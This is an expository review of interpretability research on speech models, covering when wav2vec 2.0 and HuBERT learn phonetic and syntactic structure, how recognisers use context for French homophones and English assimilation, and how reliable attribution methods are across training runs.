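Researchers cannot tell from a finished model the order in which it learned things, so in 2026 de Heer Kloots and colleagues saved six models at many points during training. They trained all six on the same 831 hours of Dutch. Two were wav2vec 2.0 models, two were HuBERT models from the first training round, and two were HuBERT models from the second. The models in each pair differed only in their random starting weights.

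The researchers measured nine kinds of structure in every layer, at every thousandth step up to 100,000:

| Structure | Material | Method |
|---|---|---|
| Acoustics | MFCCs of phones | RSA |
| Phones | 37 Dutch speech sounds | Clustering |
| Syllable forms | 100 syllables | Clustering |
| Syllable types | 20 patterns, such as consonant-vowel-consonant | Clustering |
| Word forms | 250 words | Clustering |
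| Word meaning | fastText embeddings | RSA |
| Homophones | Words that sound the same but differ in spelling | ABX |
| Part of speech | Nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs | Clustering |
| Syntax | Links between the words of a sentence | Structural probe |

De Heer Kloots and colleagues measured clustering with the silhouette score after LDA rather than with a classifier's accuracy, because earlier work on text models had found that classifiers can miss subtle changes during training. For part of speech, they fitted the LDA projection on one set of words and tested it on others, so a high score could not come from recognising individual words.

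The homophone test is less about meaning than its name suggests, because many of the Dutch pairs are present and past forms of a verb, such as "aanbelanden" and "aanbelandden", or singular and plural forms. The recordings all come from one man's audiobooks, which rules out confusion between speakers but also means the results don't show how structure generalises across voices.

For comparison, the researchers analysed a wav2vec 2.0 model trained for 100,000 steps on 900 hours of environmental sound. This training data may include some speech. Orhan, Diego-Simón and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Emergence of Phonemic, Syntactic, and Semantic Representations in Artificial Neural Networks* that speech makes up about 8 percent of the environmental recordings used to train such networks. If anything, speech in the baseline's training data would make the lead of the Dutch models look smaller than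 it is.

### The structural probe

The tree kernel in the earlier work on syntax compares whole sentences, whereas the structural probe, which John Hewitt and Christopher Manning introduced for text models in 2019, is used to find structure within a single sentence. The probe uses a dependency tree, which links each word to the word it depends on. In "the dog chased a cat", the links are the–dog, dog–chased, chased–cat and a–cat. The tree distance between two words is the number of links on the path between them, so "the" and "cat" are 3 apart.

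The probe learns a linear projection $B$ in which squared distances between the words' activation vectors match the tree distances $d_{ij}$:

$$\min_B \sum_{i,j} \Big|\, d_{ij} - \lVert B(h_i - h_j) \rVert^2 \,\Big|$$

For a new sentence, a program joins all the words into the tree whose links have the smallest total predicted distance. The score is the share of links that match a reference tree. In the Dutch study, forced alignment supplied the word boundaries and a parser supplied the reference trees. About 12 percent of the parser's links are wrong, according to its documentation.

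A network that represented only word order could score well. Linking each word in the example to the next gives the–dog, dog–chased, chased–a and a–cat, and three of these four links are correct. De Heer Kloots and colleagues therefore compared the predicted trees with such chains as well as with the correct parses. The trees from the speech-trained models eventually matched the parses more closely than they matched the chains, while the trees from the non-speech network matched the chains more closely.

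Orhan and colleagues found the same difference between wav2vec 2.0 models trained on English and models trained on French, music or environmental sounds, so chains do not fully explain the result. Word identity remains a possible shortcut, as in the tree-kernel tests.

### The order of learning

The wav2vec 2.0 models learned acoustic structure first. Its score rose steeply over the first 10,000 training steps and then stayed roughly level. At around 10,000 steps, most of the other measures began to exceed those of the non-speech network. Part of speech did so only after about 25,000 steps, and syntax after about 50,000.

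A model could represent acoustics well and still recognise words poorly. After fine-tuning, a wav2vec 2.0 model saved at 10,000 steps got 72 percent of the words in short read sentences wrong, compared with 30 percent for the version saved at 100,000 steps. Training for another 100,000 steps hardly changed most of the structural measures, but scores for syntax kept improving in all the models tested.

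The order was similar for models with different starting weights, so it was not an accident of one training run. But it did not always run from simple to abstract, since meaning and homophones sometimes levelled off before word forms. To compare the measures, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve to each one and marked the step at which it reached 95 percent of its maximum score. Measures that start high tend to reach this threshold sooner. If an ABX score rises from 0.5, the level of guessing, to 0.6, it passes 95 percent of its maximum at 0.57, with nearly a third of the improvement still to come.

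Tanibata and colleagues extended the comparison to pitch and stress in models trained on English. The pitch and stress measures did not all level off early, as they should have if networks learned suprasegmental features before phonemes. By 10,000 steps, a probe on the lowest layers could already explain 82 percent of the variation in absolute pitch. Whether a pitch was high or low for the speaker became easier to decode only gradually, with the F1 score rising from 0.74 after 100 steps to about 0.85.

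For stress, the F1 score rose from about 0.6 to 0.87 or 0.88. wav2vec 2.0 had nearly reached that level after 50,000 steps, while HuBERT kept improving. As reported earlier, phone boundaries could be decoded almost from the start and phoneme identity took far longer, although both concern individual sounds. Tanibata and colleagues conclude that the order of learning depends on how far a property is from the acoustic signal. This supports the explanation in the Dutch study, but the stress result is based on less than five minutes of speech.

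### HuBERT's second training round

HuBERT's second training round changed the order of learning more than the choice between wav2vec 2.0 and HuBERT did. In its first round, HuBERT learned in much the same order as wav2vec 2.0. In the second, the curves were closer to parallel, and phones and syllables reached their maximum first, rather than acoustics.

The training targets may explain this. They come from the sixth layer of a first-round model, which already represents phones and syllables well and has discarded some acoustic detail. Learning to predict these targets therefore guides a network towards phones and syllables from the start.

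The second round also improved the scores for everything except acoustics. Part of speech and syntax improved even though the layer that supplied the targets had done no better on them than the non-speech network, so the new model must have got this information from the recordings while learning to predict the targets. Phone, syllable and word forms remained strong in its final layers, where first-round models lose them. Meaning and syntax peaked in earlier layers and then declined.

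Huo and Dunbar, in *Iterative refinement, not training objective, makes HuBERT behave differently from wav2vec 2.0* (2025), trained a wav2vec 2.0 model for as many steps as both HuBERT rounds combined. It still resembled the first-round models, so the extra training in HuBERT's first round does not explain why the second-round model differs. Tanibata and colleagues compared the two HuBERT rounds after 250,000 steps each and found that phonemes were easiest to decode from layer 5 in the first and layer 9 in the second. Both rounds used the same objective and number of steps, so this difference comes from the targets, though the team trained only one model per round.

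### What the trajectories say about children

Orhan and colleagues' English wav2vec 2.0 model learned phonemes before syntax. They see a broad resemblance to children, who learn to categorise phonemes before they master syntax. In the model, word meaning appeared to emerge between the two, but models trained on music or environmental sounds scored about as well on word meaning, so that score mostly reflects how words sound.

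The phonemic structure emerged in the model after about a billion words, while children hear around 10 million in their first year. Orhan and colleagues estimate that models need 100 to 10,000 times as much data as children. Their count includes repetitions, and the gap is much smaller if one counts only new speech. At 150 words a minute, the 900 hours of audiobooks contain about 8 million words, so the model went through them more than a hundred times.

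The models do not resemble children in the order in which they learn tone. Several studies have found that children become sensitive to tone before consonants and vowels, but Shen and colleagues, who saved their English and Mandarin models every 5,000 steps, found no obvious difference between the learning curves for tones and consonants. Checkpoints that far apart could miss an early difference, since Tanibata and colleagues found that models learn some properties almost completely within the first few thousand steps.

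*Emergence of Language in the Developing Brain* (2025) compares language models with brain activity instead of behaviour. It uses recordings from 46 children, teenagers and adults with electrodes implanted for epilepsy monitoring, taken as they listened to "The Little Prince". Orhan and colleagues cite it as evidence that changes in models during training resemble changes in the brain as children develop. But a model and a child could learn in the same order for different reasons, and the HuBERT results show that changing only a network's training targets can change the order in which it learns.

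Even within one network, the order of learning does not show what depends on what. The same curves would appear whether syntax came last because the network must first learn to tell words apart, or because it only starts combining information across several words late in training, however well it already represents each word.

De Heer Kloots and colleagues therefore call for causal experiments, such as suppressing information about word forms throughout training and checking whether syntax still emerges. In 2024, Angelica Chen and colleagues ran an experiment of this kind on syntax in a text model. In a speech model, the intervention would have to remove information about word forms without removing information about the words' part of speech or timing. Otherwise, if the model failed to learn syntax, researchers could not tell which of these it had needed.

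## How speech recognisers use context to interpret ambiguous sounds

A probe can show that a frame's activation vector contains certain information, but not whether that information came from the sound at that frame or from the rest of the sentence. Ambiguous sounds help to separate these two sources. If two words sound the same and a recogniser still spells them correctly, it must have used other parts of the recording or the text it has already written. Researchers in Tilburg and Amsterdam have studied such ambiguity in French words that differ only in spelling and in English consonants that change because of the next word.

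### French homophones

"Livre" (book) and "livres" (books) sound the same in French, but the articles "le" and "les" sound different. To spell the last word of "Elle a perdu les livres" ("She lost the books"), a recogniser has to use the article to determine whether the noun is singular or plural. In *Homophone Disambiguation Reveals Patterns of Context Mixing in Speech Transformers*, Mohebbi, Chrupała and colleagues (2023) call "les" the cue word and "livres" the target word. French grammar determines which word is the cue, so they knew in advance what a good measure of context mixing should show and could test the measures as well as the models.

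They searched the French test recordings of Common Voice, a collection of short sentences read aloud by volunteers, and kept 1,000 examples. In 720 of these, an article or similar word is the cue for a noun. In 257, a pronoun is the cue for a verb, as in "ils ignorent" ("they do not know"), and in 23, a whole noun phrase is the cue for a verb. They excluded words whose plural sounds different, such as "oeil" and "yeux" (eye and eyes).

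The pronouns are a less clean test than the articles. "Il" and "ils" sound alike before a consonant, so the pronoun can be ambiguous. Before a vowel, the plural adds a /z/ that runs into the verb, so some of the evidence may fall within the target word.

The five models differ in how they produce text. Two are encoder-only models, and the other three are the base, small and medium versions of the encoder-decoder model Whisper. The encoder-only models, XLSR-53 and XLSR-1, are large wav2vec 2.0 models with 24 layers, fine-tuned for French speech recognition. XLSR-53 was trained on 56,000 hours of speech in 53 languages, and XLSR-1 on 7,000 hours of French. Mohebbi and colleagues kept only sentences in which all five models spelled the cue and the target correctly, so the study does not explain why the models sometimes fail.

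### Three measures of context mixing

In each layer, a transformer has several attention heads that work in parallel. Each head computes three short vectors from the activation vector at every position: a query, a key and a value. The attention weight that position $i$ gives to position $j$ is

$$\alpha_{i,j} = \underset{j}{\mathrm{softmax}}\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right)$$

where $d$ is the length of the query and key vectors, and the softmax makes the weights positive and sum to 1. The head multiplies each value vector $v_j$ by its weight, adds up the results and converts the sum with a matrix $W_O$. The layer then adds the output of all heads to the old vector at position $i$ and passes the total through a feed-forward network, which processes each position separately. The result is the new activation vector $\tilde x_i$.

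Raw attention uses $\alpha_{i,j}$ itself as the measure of how much $j$ contributes to $i$. Attention norm also takes into account the size of what the head transfers:

$$\lVert \alpha_{i,j}\, v_j W_O \rVert$$

Value zeroing sets the value vectors of $j$ to zero in all heads of a layer, recomputes the output of that layer, and measures the change as a cosine distance:

$$1 - \cos\big(\tilde x_i,\ \tilde x_i^{\neg j}\big)$$

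Here $\tilde x_i^{\neg j}$ is the activation vector at position $i$ without the contribution of $j$.

Suppose the old vector at "livres" is (1, 0). A single head gives a weight of 0.9 to a pause and 0.1 to "les", whose value vectors are (0.1, 0) and (0, 5) respectively. Raw attention ranks the pause above "les". But the pause contributes only (0.09, 0), while "les" contributes (0, 0.5), so the attention norms are 0.09 and 0.5. If $W_O$ and the feed-forward network change nothing, the new vector is (1.09, 0.5). Zeroing the pause's value vector moves the new vector by a cosine distance of 0.0006, and zeroing that of "les" moves it by 0.09.

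Value zeroing resembles the omission scores that the group had used on Imaginet. Omission scores require deleting a word from the input, which changes the queries and keys, and therefore the attention weights among the remaining words. Value zeroing leaves the attention weights in the layer being analysed unchanged and removes only what the word passes on to other positions. Unlike attention norm, it also includes the effect of the feed-forward network.

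Mohebbi, Zuidema, Chrupała and Alishahi first developed value zeroing for text models in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023). They tested it on BERT by having the model fill in words such as "do" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne", where "pictures" is the cue. Raw attention identified the cue words worse than random scores did. Of the measures compared, value zeroing agreed most closely with a separate test that removed each word from the input and measured the drop in the probability of the right answer. The correlation was only 0.26 for the original BERT and 0.31 for a fine-tuned version, so even the best measure was a loose guide to what affected the output.

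### From frames to words

The average word in the French recordings lasted 369 milliseconds and covered 19 encoder frames. Mohebbi and colleagues located the words by forced alignment and converted each start or end time $t$ to a frame number:

$$f = \left\lceil \frac{t}{\mathcal{T}} \times T \right\rceil$$

where $\mathcal{T}$ is the length of the recording and $T$ is its number of frames. Whisper pads every recording with silence to 30 seconds, which its encoder turns into 1,500 frames. A word that lasts from 0.60 to 0.97 seconds therefore runs from frame 30 to frame 49.

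Let $\mathcal{I}$ be the frames of the target word and $\mathcal{J}$ those of the cue. For raw attention, the word-level score is the average over all pairs of frames and all heads $h$:

$$\mathrm{score}(i,j) = \underset{h,\; n \in \mathcal{I},\; m \in \mathcal{J}}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \alpha^h_{n,m}$$

Attention norm uses the same average. For value zeroing, they zeroed all frames of the cue at once and averaged the change over the frames of the target:

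$$\mathrm{score}(i,j) = \underset{n \in \mathcal{I}}{\mathrm{mean}}\ \Big[1 - \cos\big(\tilde x_n,\ \tilde x_n^{\neg j}\big)\Big]$$

Zeroing the frames together matters because neighbouring frames contain much of the same information. Removing only one frame at a time could let the others make up for the loss, as "computer" does for a missing "laptop" in the omission scores.

Finally, they rescaled the scores to sum to 1 across all words in a sentence, so the cue contribution is the cue's share of the total. In Whisper, they computed it separately for three routes: between frames in the encoder, between written words in the decoder, and from encoder frames to written words through cross-attention, the part of the decoder that takes in the audio.

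Errors in the forced alignment carry over to these scores. The scores are also based on the assumption that the frames of "les" still represent "les" in the deeper layers, but earlier layers may already have spread its information to other frames.

### Where the cue reaches the target

In XLSR-53, the cue contributed most to the target in the middle of the network, especially in layers 10, 12 and 15. With random weights, the contribution was low and about the same in every layer. XLSR-1 showed the same pattern as XLSR-53.

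In the encoder of the medium Whisper model, the cue contribution was hardly higher than with random weights, apart from a slight rise in layers 19 to 21 and 23 to 24. It was much higher in the decoder, where the cue's influence came mostly from the article Whisper had already written and less from the audio frames in which the speaker pronounces it. The two smaller versions showed the same pattern.

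Attention norm and value zeroing showed largely the same pattern, but raw attention was nearly uniform across layers and showed little of it. Attention norm and raw attention are both averaged over many frames and heads in the same way, so the difference must come mainly from the value vectors, which raw attention ignores.

*Outlier Reduction with Gated Attention for Improved Post-training Quantization* (2024) describes a head in layer 31 of the large Whisper model's decoder that gives most of its attention weight to the marker that sets Whisper's task to transcription. That marker's value vector is small, so the head changes the activations very little. Similar patterns occur throughout the decoder. A high attention weight can therefore mean that a head has no information to add.

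Attention weights still have some uses, and engineers often use cross-attention to estimate when a speaker said each word. Papi, Fucci and colleagues (2025), in *Cross-Attention is Half Explanation in Speech-to-Text Models*, compared these weights with scores obtained by masking parts of the audio. The correlations were moderate to strong, but the weights captured only about half of what mattered in the input. The weights matched the scores better, at 52 to 75 percent, when Papi and colleagues masked the encoder's output vectors instead. This suggests that context mixing in the encoder causes some of the mismatch, since a frame the decoder attends to may contain information from elsewhere in the recording.

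### The number probe and the silencing test

If the middle layers of XLSR-53 bring the number of "les" into the frames of "livres", a probe should detect it there. Mohebbi and colleagues trained a logistic regression on the target word's activations to predict whether the word was singular or plural. In both XLSR models, accuracy rose sharply in the middle layers, notably at layer 10, and fell little after that. The low cue contribution in later layers therefore doesn't mean that they have lost the number. The contribution score measures only what the target receives from the cue's frames in that layer, and the target may already contain the information.

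In Whisper's encoders, accuracy rose gradually with depth. In the medium version, it jumped at layer 20, where the cue contribution also rose. The gap between encoder and decoder was smaller in larger versions. So Whisper's encoder represents some number information, even though the cue contribution there is low.

Probes of the decoder reached accuracy close to 100 percent, but they also scored very high on decoders with random weights. "Livre" and "livres" are different symbols in the decoder, so a probe can learn which spellings are plural without using the article.

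Neither the mixing scores nor the probe shows that a model uses the cue to choose a spelling. For that, Mohebbi and colleagues removed the cue from the input and measured how much the probability of the correct target word fell:

| Model | What they removed | Effect on the correct spelling |
|---|---|---|
| XLSR | Spoken cue | Large drop |
| Whisper | Spoken cue | Hardly any drop |
| Whisper | Written cue | Large drop |
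| Whisper | Both | Large drop |

They removed the spoken cue by silencing its part of the recording, and the written cue by replacing it with an "unknown" symbol in the text given to the decoder.

The drop in the XLSR models when the article was silenced suggests that they relied on it to distinguish "livre" from "livres". If slight differences in pronunciation had been enough to tell the words apart, silencing the article should have had little effect.

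The second row of the table shows that Whisper no longer needs the spoken article once the decoder has been given the correct one in writing. It still needs to process the spoken "les" to write the word itself. The third row is more informative, because the spoken article was still available but did not make up for the missing written one. Part of the drop could come from the unusual symbol that replaced the written article. Replacing an unrelated written word would have shown how large this part is, but the study did not test that.

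A newer kind of system also relies more on text than on speech. In *Listening or Reading?*, Romero-Díaz, Gállego and colleagues (2025) extended a 7-billion-parameter text translation model to accept speech. The model transcribes an English recording, then translates it with access to both the recording and the transcript. According to value zeroing, speech accounted for only 2.3 percent of the contributions to the translation. The researchers also inserted errors into the transcript, for example changing "The crust is about 70 km thick" to "The sun shines about 70 km thick". Translation quality fell almost as fast as when the model had no access to the recording.

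This preference depends on training. When Romero-Díaz and colleagues put errors into the transcripts of a quarter of the training examples, the model learned to use the recording to correct them, and its translations got only slightly worse even with 30 percent of the transcript's words changed. Yet the contribution of speech, as measured by value zeroing, rose only to 5.1 percent. An input with a small share can therefore have a large effect on the output, which is a reason not to treat the shares as measures of influence.

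### One cue and one kind of model

Each French target has only one cue, but many sentences have several. In *How Language Models Prioritize Contextual Grammatical Cues?*, Amirzadeh, Alishahi and Mohebbi (2024) used short biographies to study how text models handle multiple cues. In "Ron Masak is an American actor. He began as a stage performer", for example, the name, "actor" and "He" all help to predict that a later pronoun will be "his". BERT relied mainly on the first cue and GPT-2 on the last. Whisper's decoder, like GPT-2, generates text from left to right, so it might also favour the last cue, but the French data cannot show whether it does.

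The French cues are also purely grammatical. *HearInContext* (2026) tests whether recognisers can use meaning instead. The same recording can be heard as "flour" or "flower", and the only clue is an assistant's previous reply, which mentions neither word. The benchmark separates such clues from hints that name the target word, because a model that improves after such a hint may be copying the word.

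All five models in the French study learned from transcriptions at some stage, so it is unclear whether the middle layers of XLSR-53 learned to combine article and noun from audio alone or only during fine-tuning. The Dutch models of de Heer Kloots and colleagues were trained without transcriptions, and they separated homophones, including singular and plural forms, better than a network trained on non-speech sounds. But de Heer Kloots and colleagues acknowledge that the two words in a pair may differ slightly in pronunciation, and their study has no silencing test to rule out that the models relied on such differences.

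### When "clean pan" becomes "cleam pan"

In the second case, the sound itself changes, whereas in the French examples the ambiguity lies in the spelling. English speakers often pronounce "clean pan" as "cleam pan" because they close their lips early for the /p/. Linguists call this place assimilation. Listeners usually perceive "clean" without noticing the change.

They could do this by replacing "cleam", which is not a word, with the nearest word, or by using the pattern that /n/ can turn into /m/ before sounds made with the lips, such as /p/ and /b/. The first method should work equally well in "cleam pan" and "cleam spoon", but the second should help only with "cleam pan", because an /s/ doesn't turn /n/ into /m/.

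*Perception of Phonological Assimilation by Neural Speech Recognition Models* (Pouw, de Heer Kloots and colleagues, 2024) used this contrast to test a 12-layer wav2vec 2.0 model fine-tuned for speech recognition. The first set of recordings came from a study of human listeners. Its 144 recordings combine 16 words, such as "clean", "sweet" and "bad", with three following words and three carrier sentences each. In a third of the recordings, the speaker changed the word's final consonant before a word that can cause the change. In another third, the speaker changed it before a word that cannot, and in the rest the speaker pronounced the word normally. The changes were complete, so no trace of the original consonant could help the model.

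The model wrote the intended consonant in 36 of the 48 sentences where the change was natural and in 19 of the 48 where it was not. The following sound therefore matters, but knowledge of words probably does too, since the model corrected 40 percent of the unnatural cases and some of its errors replaced non-words with real words. It transcribed "wep socks" once as "wept socks", and "plaing churches" as "playing churches".

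The frequency of word pairs explains only part of the difference. The model tended to give the intended consonant a higher probability in pairs that were more frequent in the fine-tuning data, with a correlation of 0.40. But it correctly wrote "mad brother", which never occurs in that data, and twice wrote "greak match", although "great match" occurs about 40 times.

In their second experiment, Pouw and colleagues used 38 pairs of sentences in which the changed word is also a real word. In "I think a quick rum picks you up", the speaker could have meant "run", because the /p/ of "picks" can turn /n/ into /m/. In "I think a quick rum does you good", the speaker can only have meant "rum". The model wrote words like "run" much less often than it had corrected non-words, but it still wrote them more often before sounds like the /p/ in "picks" than before sounds like the /d/ in "does". This is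 the best evidence that the model has learned the sound pattern, because it can't get the answer by rejecting a non-word.

They then put a sentence in front that makes "run" more likely: "It's best to start the day with a burst of activity". People use such hints, but the model corrected the consonant equally often after this sentence, an unrelated sentence and silence. The hint did not raise the average probability of the intended consonant either, which was 0.14 after the helpful sentence and 0.17 after silence. In a first test, Whisper corrected more consonants overall, but the preceding sentence again made no difference.

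One reason may be that speech encoders use little distant context. In *Effective Context in Neural Speech Models*, Meng, Goldwater and Tang (2025) cut off HuBERT's input at different distances from a frame and found that sound more than about two seconds away had little effect on the frame's activations. Most of the influence came from the frame itself and its close neighbours, and the pattern was similar in wav2vec 2.0. However, the helpful sentence may have ended within two seconds of "rum", so distance might not be the whole explanation. Training a model to predict characters frame by frame also does little to teach it what a previous sentence implies.

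### From the sound to the intended consonant

Pouw and colleagues next looked for the layer at which the model moves from the pronounced /m/ to the intended /n/. For each layer, they trained a probe to distinguish the two sounds in ordinary recordings, then applied it to the frame where the model had transcribed the consonant. They did the same for the other consonant pairs, such as /d/ and /b/.

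When the model wrote "cleam", the probes favoured /m/ in every layer. When it wrote "clean", they favoured /m/ until the final layers, where they switched to /n/. For normally pronounced words, they favoured /n/ throughout.

The preference for /n/ at the top of the model is almost guaranteed, because the output layer predicts the character from the last activation vector and Pouw and colleagues had sorted the examples by that character. The result for the earlier layers is more informative. They still represent the consonant as /m/, so the model first identifies the sound as pronounced and corrects it later.

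To find out what causes the correction, the researchers compared two recordings with the same changed word. The model transcribed "thim packet" as "thin packet" but left "thim leaflet" as "thim leaflet". They ran both recordings through the model and stored the output of every attention head and feed-forward network. They then ran "thim leaflet" again, replacing one of its outputs with the corresponding output from "thim packet". If the model now wrote "thin", the output from "thim packet" was enough to trigger the correction.

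They varied the place of the replacement as well as the component:

| Where they replaced activations | Which replacements changed "thim" to "thin" |
|---|---|
| A single frame of the /l/ in "leaflet" | None of the early feed-forward networks |
| That frame and three on each side | Early feed-forward networks, layers 1 to 5 |
| All of "leaflet" | The same networks, with no stronger effect |
| The word "thim" | Later feed-forward networks, and one attention head each in layers 4 and 5 |

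The third row shows that the rest of "packet" adds nothing, so the cue is the /p/ rather than the whole word. The two attention heads appear to carry this cue from the /p/ to "thim", because replacing only their value vectors at the /p/ had a similar effect. After that, only changes at "thim" make a difference.

The result for the early and late feed-forward networks also held in several other pairs of recordings. But the important attention heads varied from pair to pair, so there may be no fixed set of heads for assimilation. Pouw and colleagues replaced components one at a time, so they could have missed some that matter only in combination.

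Both recordings contain "thim", so swapping activations between them also cannot reveal how the model is affected by "thim" being a non-word. The interventions show that the /p/ is enough to change the model's interpretation in these examples, but not that the model would correct the word from the sound pattern alone. The much lower rates for "rum" and "run" suggest that it often would not.

### Probes and interventions compared

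The probes and the interventions seem to place the correction in different layers because they measure different things. The interventions show that information about /p/ reaches "thim" around layers 4 and 5, but the probes' output does not change to /n/ until the final layers. A probe that separates /n/ from /m/ cannot detect that a frame also contains information about the next sound. *Self-Supervised Speech Models Encode Phonetic Context via Position-dependent Orthogonal Subspaces* (2026) describes how a frame could contain information about both sounds, since models represent neighbouring sounds in separate directions depending on their position. The later layers would then combine the two into an /n/.

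De Heer Kloots and Zuidema found that the preference for English sound combinations, such as "tr" over "tl", emerges around the fourth transformer layer, which supports the view that context enters in the early layers. The preference was weaker but still present without fine-tuning. For tone, however, Kirby and colleagues found no such effect of context without fine-tuning. They suggest that because pitch also depends on many other things, including the speaker and the intonation of the sentence, the model is less likely to link a change in pitch to the preceding tone.

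The methods used in the two studies differ in what they change and what they measure:

| Method | What the researchers change | What they measure |
|---|---|---|
| Probe | Nothing | Whether a classifier can decode the number or consonant |
| Value zeroing | What one word passes on in one layer | Change in another word's activations |
| Silencing or blanking a word | The input | Probability of the correct spelling |
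| Swapping activations | One component at chosen frames | The character the model writes |

Value zeroing intervenes in the network but measures only the effect on activations, so a cue could change the target's vector without affecting the output. Silencing a word shows that the output depends on that word, but not which layers use it. The French study combines the two methods, and their agreement makes it likely that mixing in the middle layers of XLSR-53 determines the spelling. This is still an inference, since other layers could also carry grammatical number from the article to the noun.

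Swapping activations tests both where a model uses a cue and whether that cue affects its output. Amirzadeh and colleagues replaced a cue's value vector in their text models with the one from a version of the biography about a person of the opposite gender. The cues with the highest value zeroing scores also had the largest effect on the predicted pronoun, which supports using value zeroing to identify the cues these text models use. The equivalent test for XLSR-53 would be to replace the value vectors of "les" with those of "le" in layers 10 to 15 and check whether the model still writes the final "s" of "livres".

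## Attributing a model's output to parts of the audio

In the French homophone study, the researchers knew from grammar which word to silence, but usually nobody knows in advance which part of a recording matters. If a network labels a speaker as angry, it could be responding to a word, a rise in pitch or a door slamming in the background. Feature attribution methods score each part of the input by how much it contributed to the output. Researchers developed these methods mainly for images and text, and the Tilburg group has tested how well they work on speech.

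### Gradients and perturbations

Gradient methods use the slope of the output with respect to each input number. The simplest, saliency, is the slope itself:

$$s_i = \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}$$

where $f(x)$ is the network's score for its answer. Saliency can miss an input that matters. Suppose the output equals the loudness of one sound but never exceeds 1, and the loudness is 2. A small change in loudness has no effect, so the saliency is 0, although removing the sound would lower the output from 1 to 0.

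Integrated gradients avoids this by averaging the slopes along a path from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as silence, to the actual input:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f\big(x' + a(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\, da$$

In the example, the slope is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so its average is 0.5. The score is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the difference the sound makes to the model's output.

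Perturbation methods change the input and measure the effect. Feature ablation replaces one part at a time with the baseline, much as omission scores do with words. LIME masks many random combinations of parts and fits a linear regression to the results:

$$f(z) \approx w_0 + \sum_j w_j z_j$$

Here $z_j$ is 1 if part $j$ is present and 0 if it is masked, and the weight $w_j$ is the score of that part.

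The analyst has to choose which parts of the audio to score. With wav2vec 2.0, these can be the 32,000 samples of a two-second waveform or the 99 vectors that the convolutional layers produce from it. The analyst can also score a spectrogram by adding a step before the network that converts the spectrogram back into a waveform. Gradient methods score every input number, and the analyst can then add up or average the scores over a frame or a word. Perturbation methods can also mask a whole word at once.

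### Agreement between nine training runs

*On the reliability of feature attribution methods for speech classification* (Shen, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the reliability of a method from its validity. A method is reliable if it gives the same result when repeated under similar conditions, and valid if it measures what it is supposed to measure, which here means the parts of the input that determine the output. A kitchen scale that always shows 50 grams too much is reliable but not valid. The study tests only reliability, because scores that vary from one measurement to the next are of little use whatever they measure.

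The researchers fine-tuned wav2vec 2.0 nine times for each of three tasks, changing only the random seed. The first two tasks, identifying a speaker's gender and telling 40 speakers apart, used 12,040 recordings from Common Voice. The third was intent classification, which means identifying the action, object and location in a spoken command such as "turn on the lights in the kitchen". Accuracy was 99.0 percent for telling speakers apart and at least 99.7 percent for the other tasks.

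For each recording $n$, let $T_i(n)$ be the 20 percent of input positions with the highest attribution scores in run $i$. Inter-seed agreement (ISA) is the average share of these positions that two runs have in common:

$$\mathrm{ISA} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{|T_i(n) \cap T_j(n)|}{|T_i(n)|}$$

In an utterance of 100 frames, each run selects 20. If two runs share 12 of them, the agreement is 12/20, or 0.6. If the scores were random, each frame selected in one run would have a 20 percent chance of being selected in the other, so the runs would share 4 frames on average, an agreement of 0.2. Nine runs give 36 pairs to compare.

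| How the researchers obtained the scores | Intent classification | Gender and speaker |
|---|---|---|
| Scores at full resolution | Mostly below 0.6 | Mostly below 0.6, with one exception near 0.7 |
| Scores combined over each word | Never above 0.6 | Much the same as at full resolution |
| Perturbing whole words | Much higher | No consistently reliable combination |

The exception was integrated gradients applied to the output of the convolutional layers in the gender task, but its agreement still varied widely between pairs of runs. Integrated gradients was generally the most reliable method, but its agreement stayed below 0.5 for most tasks. The choice of method mattered more than the choice between waveform, spectrogram and convolutional output.

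LIME was barely better than random in most cases. Shen and colleagues masked the waveform in spans of 10 milliseconds, the finest resolution their computing resources allowed. At that resolution, LIME has to estimate 200 weights for a two-second recording, one for each span, and masking a single span may hardly affect the output.

They had expected averaging over words to smooth out small differences between runs. It may have failed partly because the scores can be positive or negative. If the frame scores in two words range from −5 to 5 but average 0.1 and 0.2, a slight change can reverse the ranking of the words. Averaging can also hide a short stretch of audio that matters. When Papi and colleagues reduced detailed attribution maps to one score per short time step, taking the maximum gave better explanations than taking the average.

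Averaging remains common. For example, to study how a detector recognises computer-generated speech, *Why Do You Say It Like That?* (2026) averages gradient-based scores over each phoneme. It then combines the scores from a collection of recordings, which may remove noise that would make the explanation of a single recording unreliable.

Perturbing whole words worked for intent classification, probably because the answer depends on particular words. The command about the kitchen lights has seven words, so the top 20 percent is only one or two words. High agreement therefore means that the runs mostly depend on the same word. Agreement was lower for location than for action and object. Shen and colleagues suggest this may reflect how far each subtask can rely on redundant words. Another possible reason is that many commands mention no room, so the correct location is "none" and no particular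 word supports that answer.

### Do equally accurate runs use the same evidence?

Low agreement points to a fault in the attribution methods only if the nine runs rely on similar features. Shen and colleagues assume they do because the runs share a starting point and give nearly identical answers, and they note that a 2020 study of text classifiers made a similar assumption. But two networks can give the same answers while relying on different features.

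Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, trained pools of 100 networks on tabular data and images, and compared attribution scores where two networks gave the same answer. They conclude that networks with similar accuracy may rely on different features. Their evidence, like that of the Tilburg study, is disagreement between attribution scores, but the Tilburg researchers interpret such disagreement as unreliability. This comparison alone cannot separate the two explanations in either study.

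*Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) points out that some methods give different scores even for the same trained network because they use random samples. Repeating LIME on one network would show how much of its disagreement comes from sampling. Saliency, integrated gradients and feature ablation involve no random sampling, so their disagreement must come from differences between the networks, though these differences may be irrelevant to the answers. For example, if the outputs of two networks differed by $0.001\sin(1000x)$, they would never differ by more than 0.001, but their slopes could differ by as much as 1.

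Agreement can also be low even when the networks use the same evidence and the method is perfect. Suppose 80 of the 100 frames in an utterance reveal the speaker's gender equally well. Tiny differences would decide which 20 frames score highest in each run, and two runs would share only 5 of them on average, for an agreement of 0.25. Shen and colleagues suggest that evidence about speakers may be spread over the whole utterance. For such tasks, low agreement shows that a list of the most important frames is unstable, but it doesn't show why.

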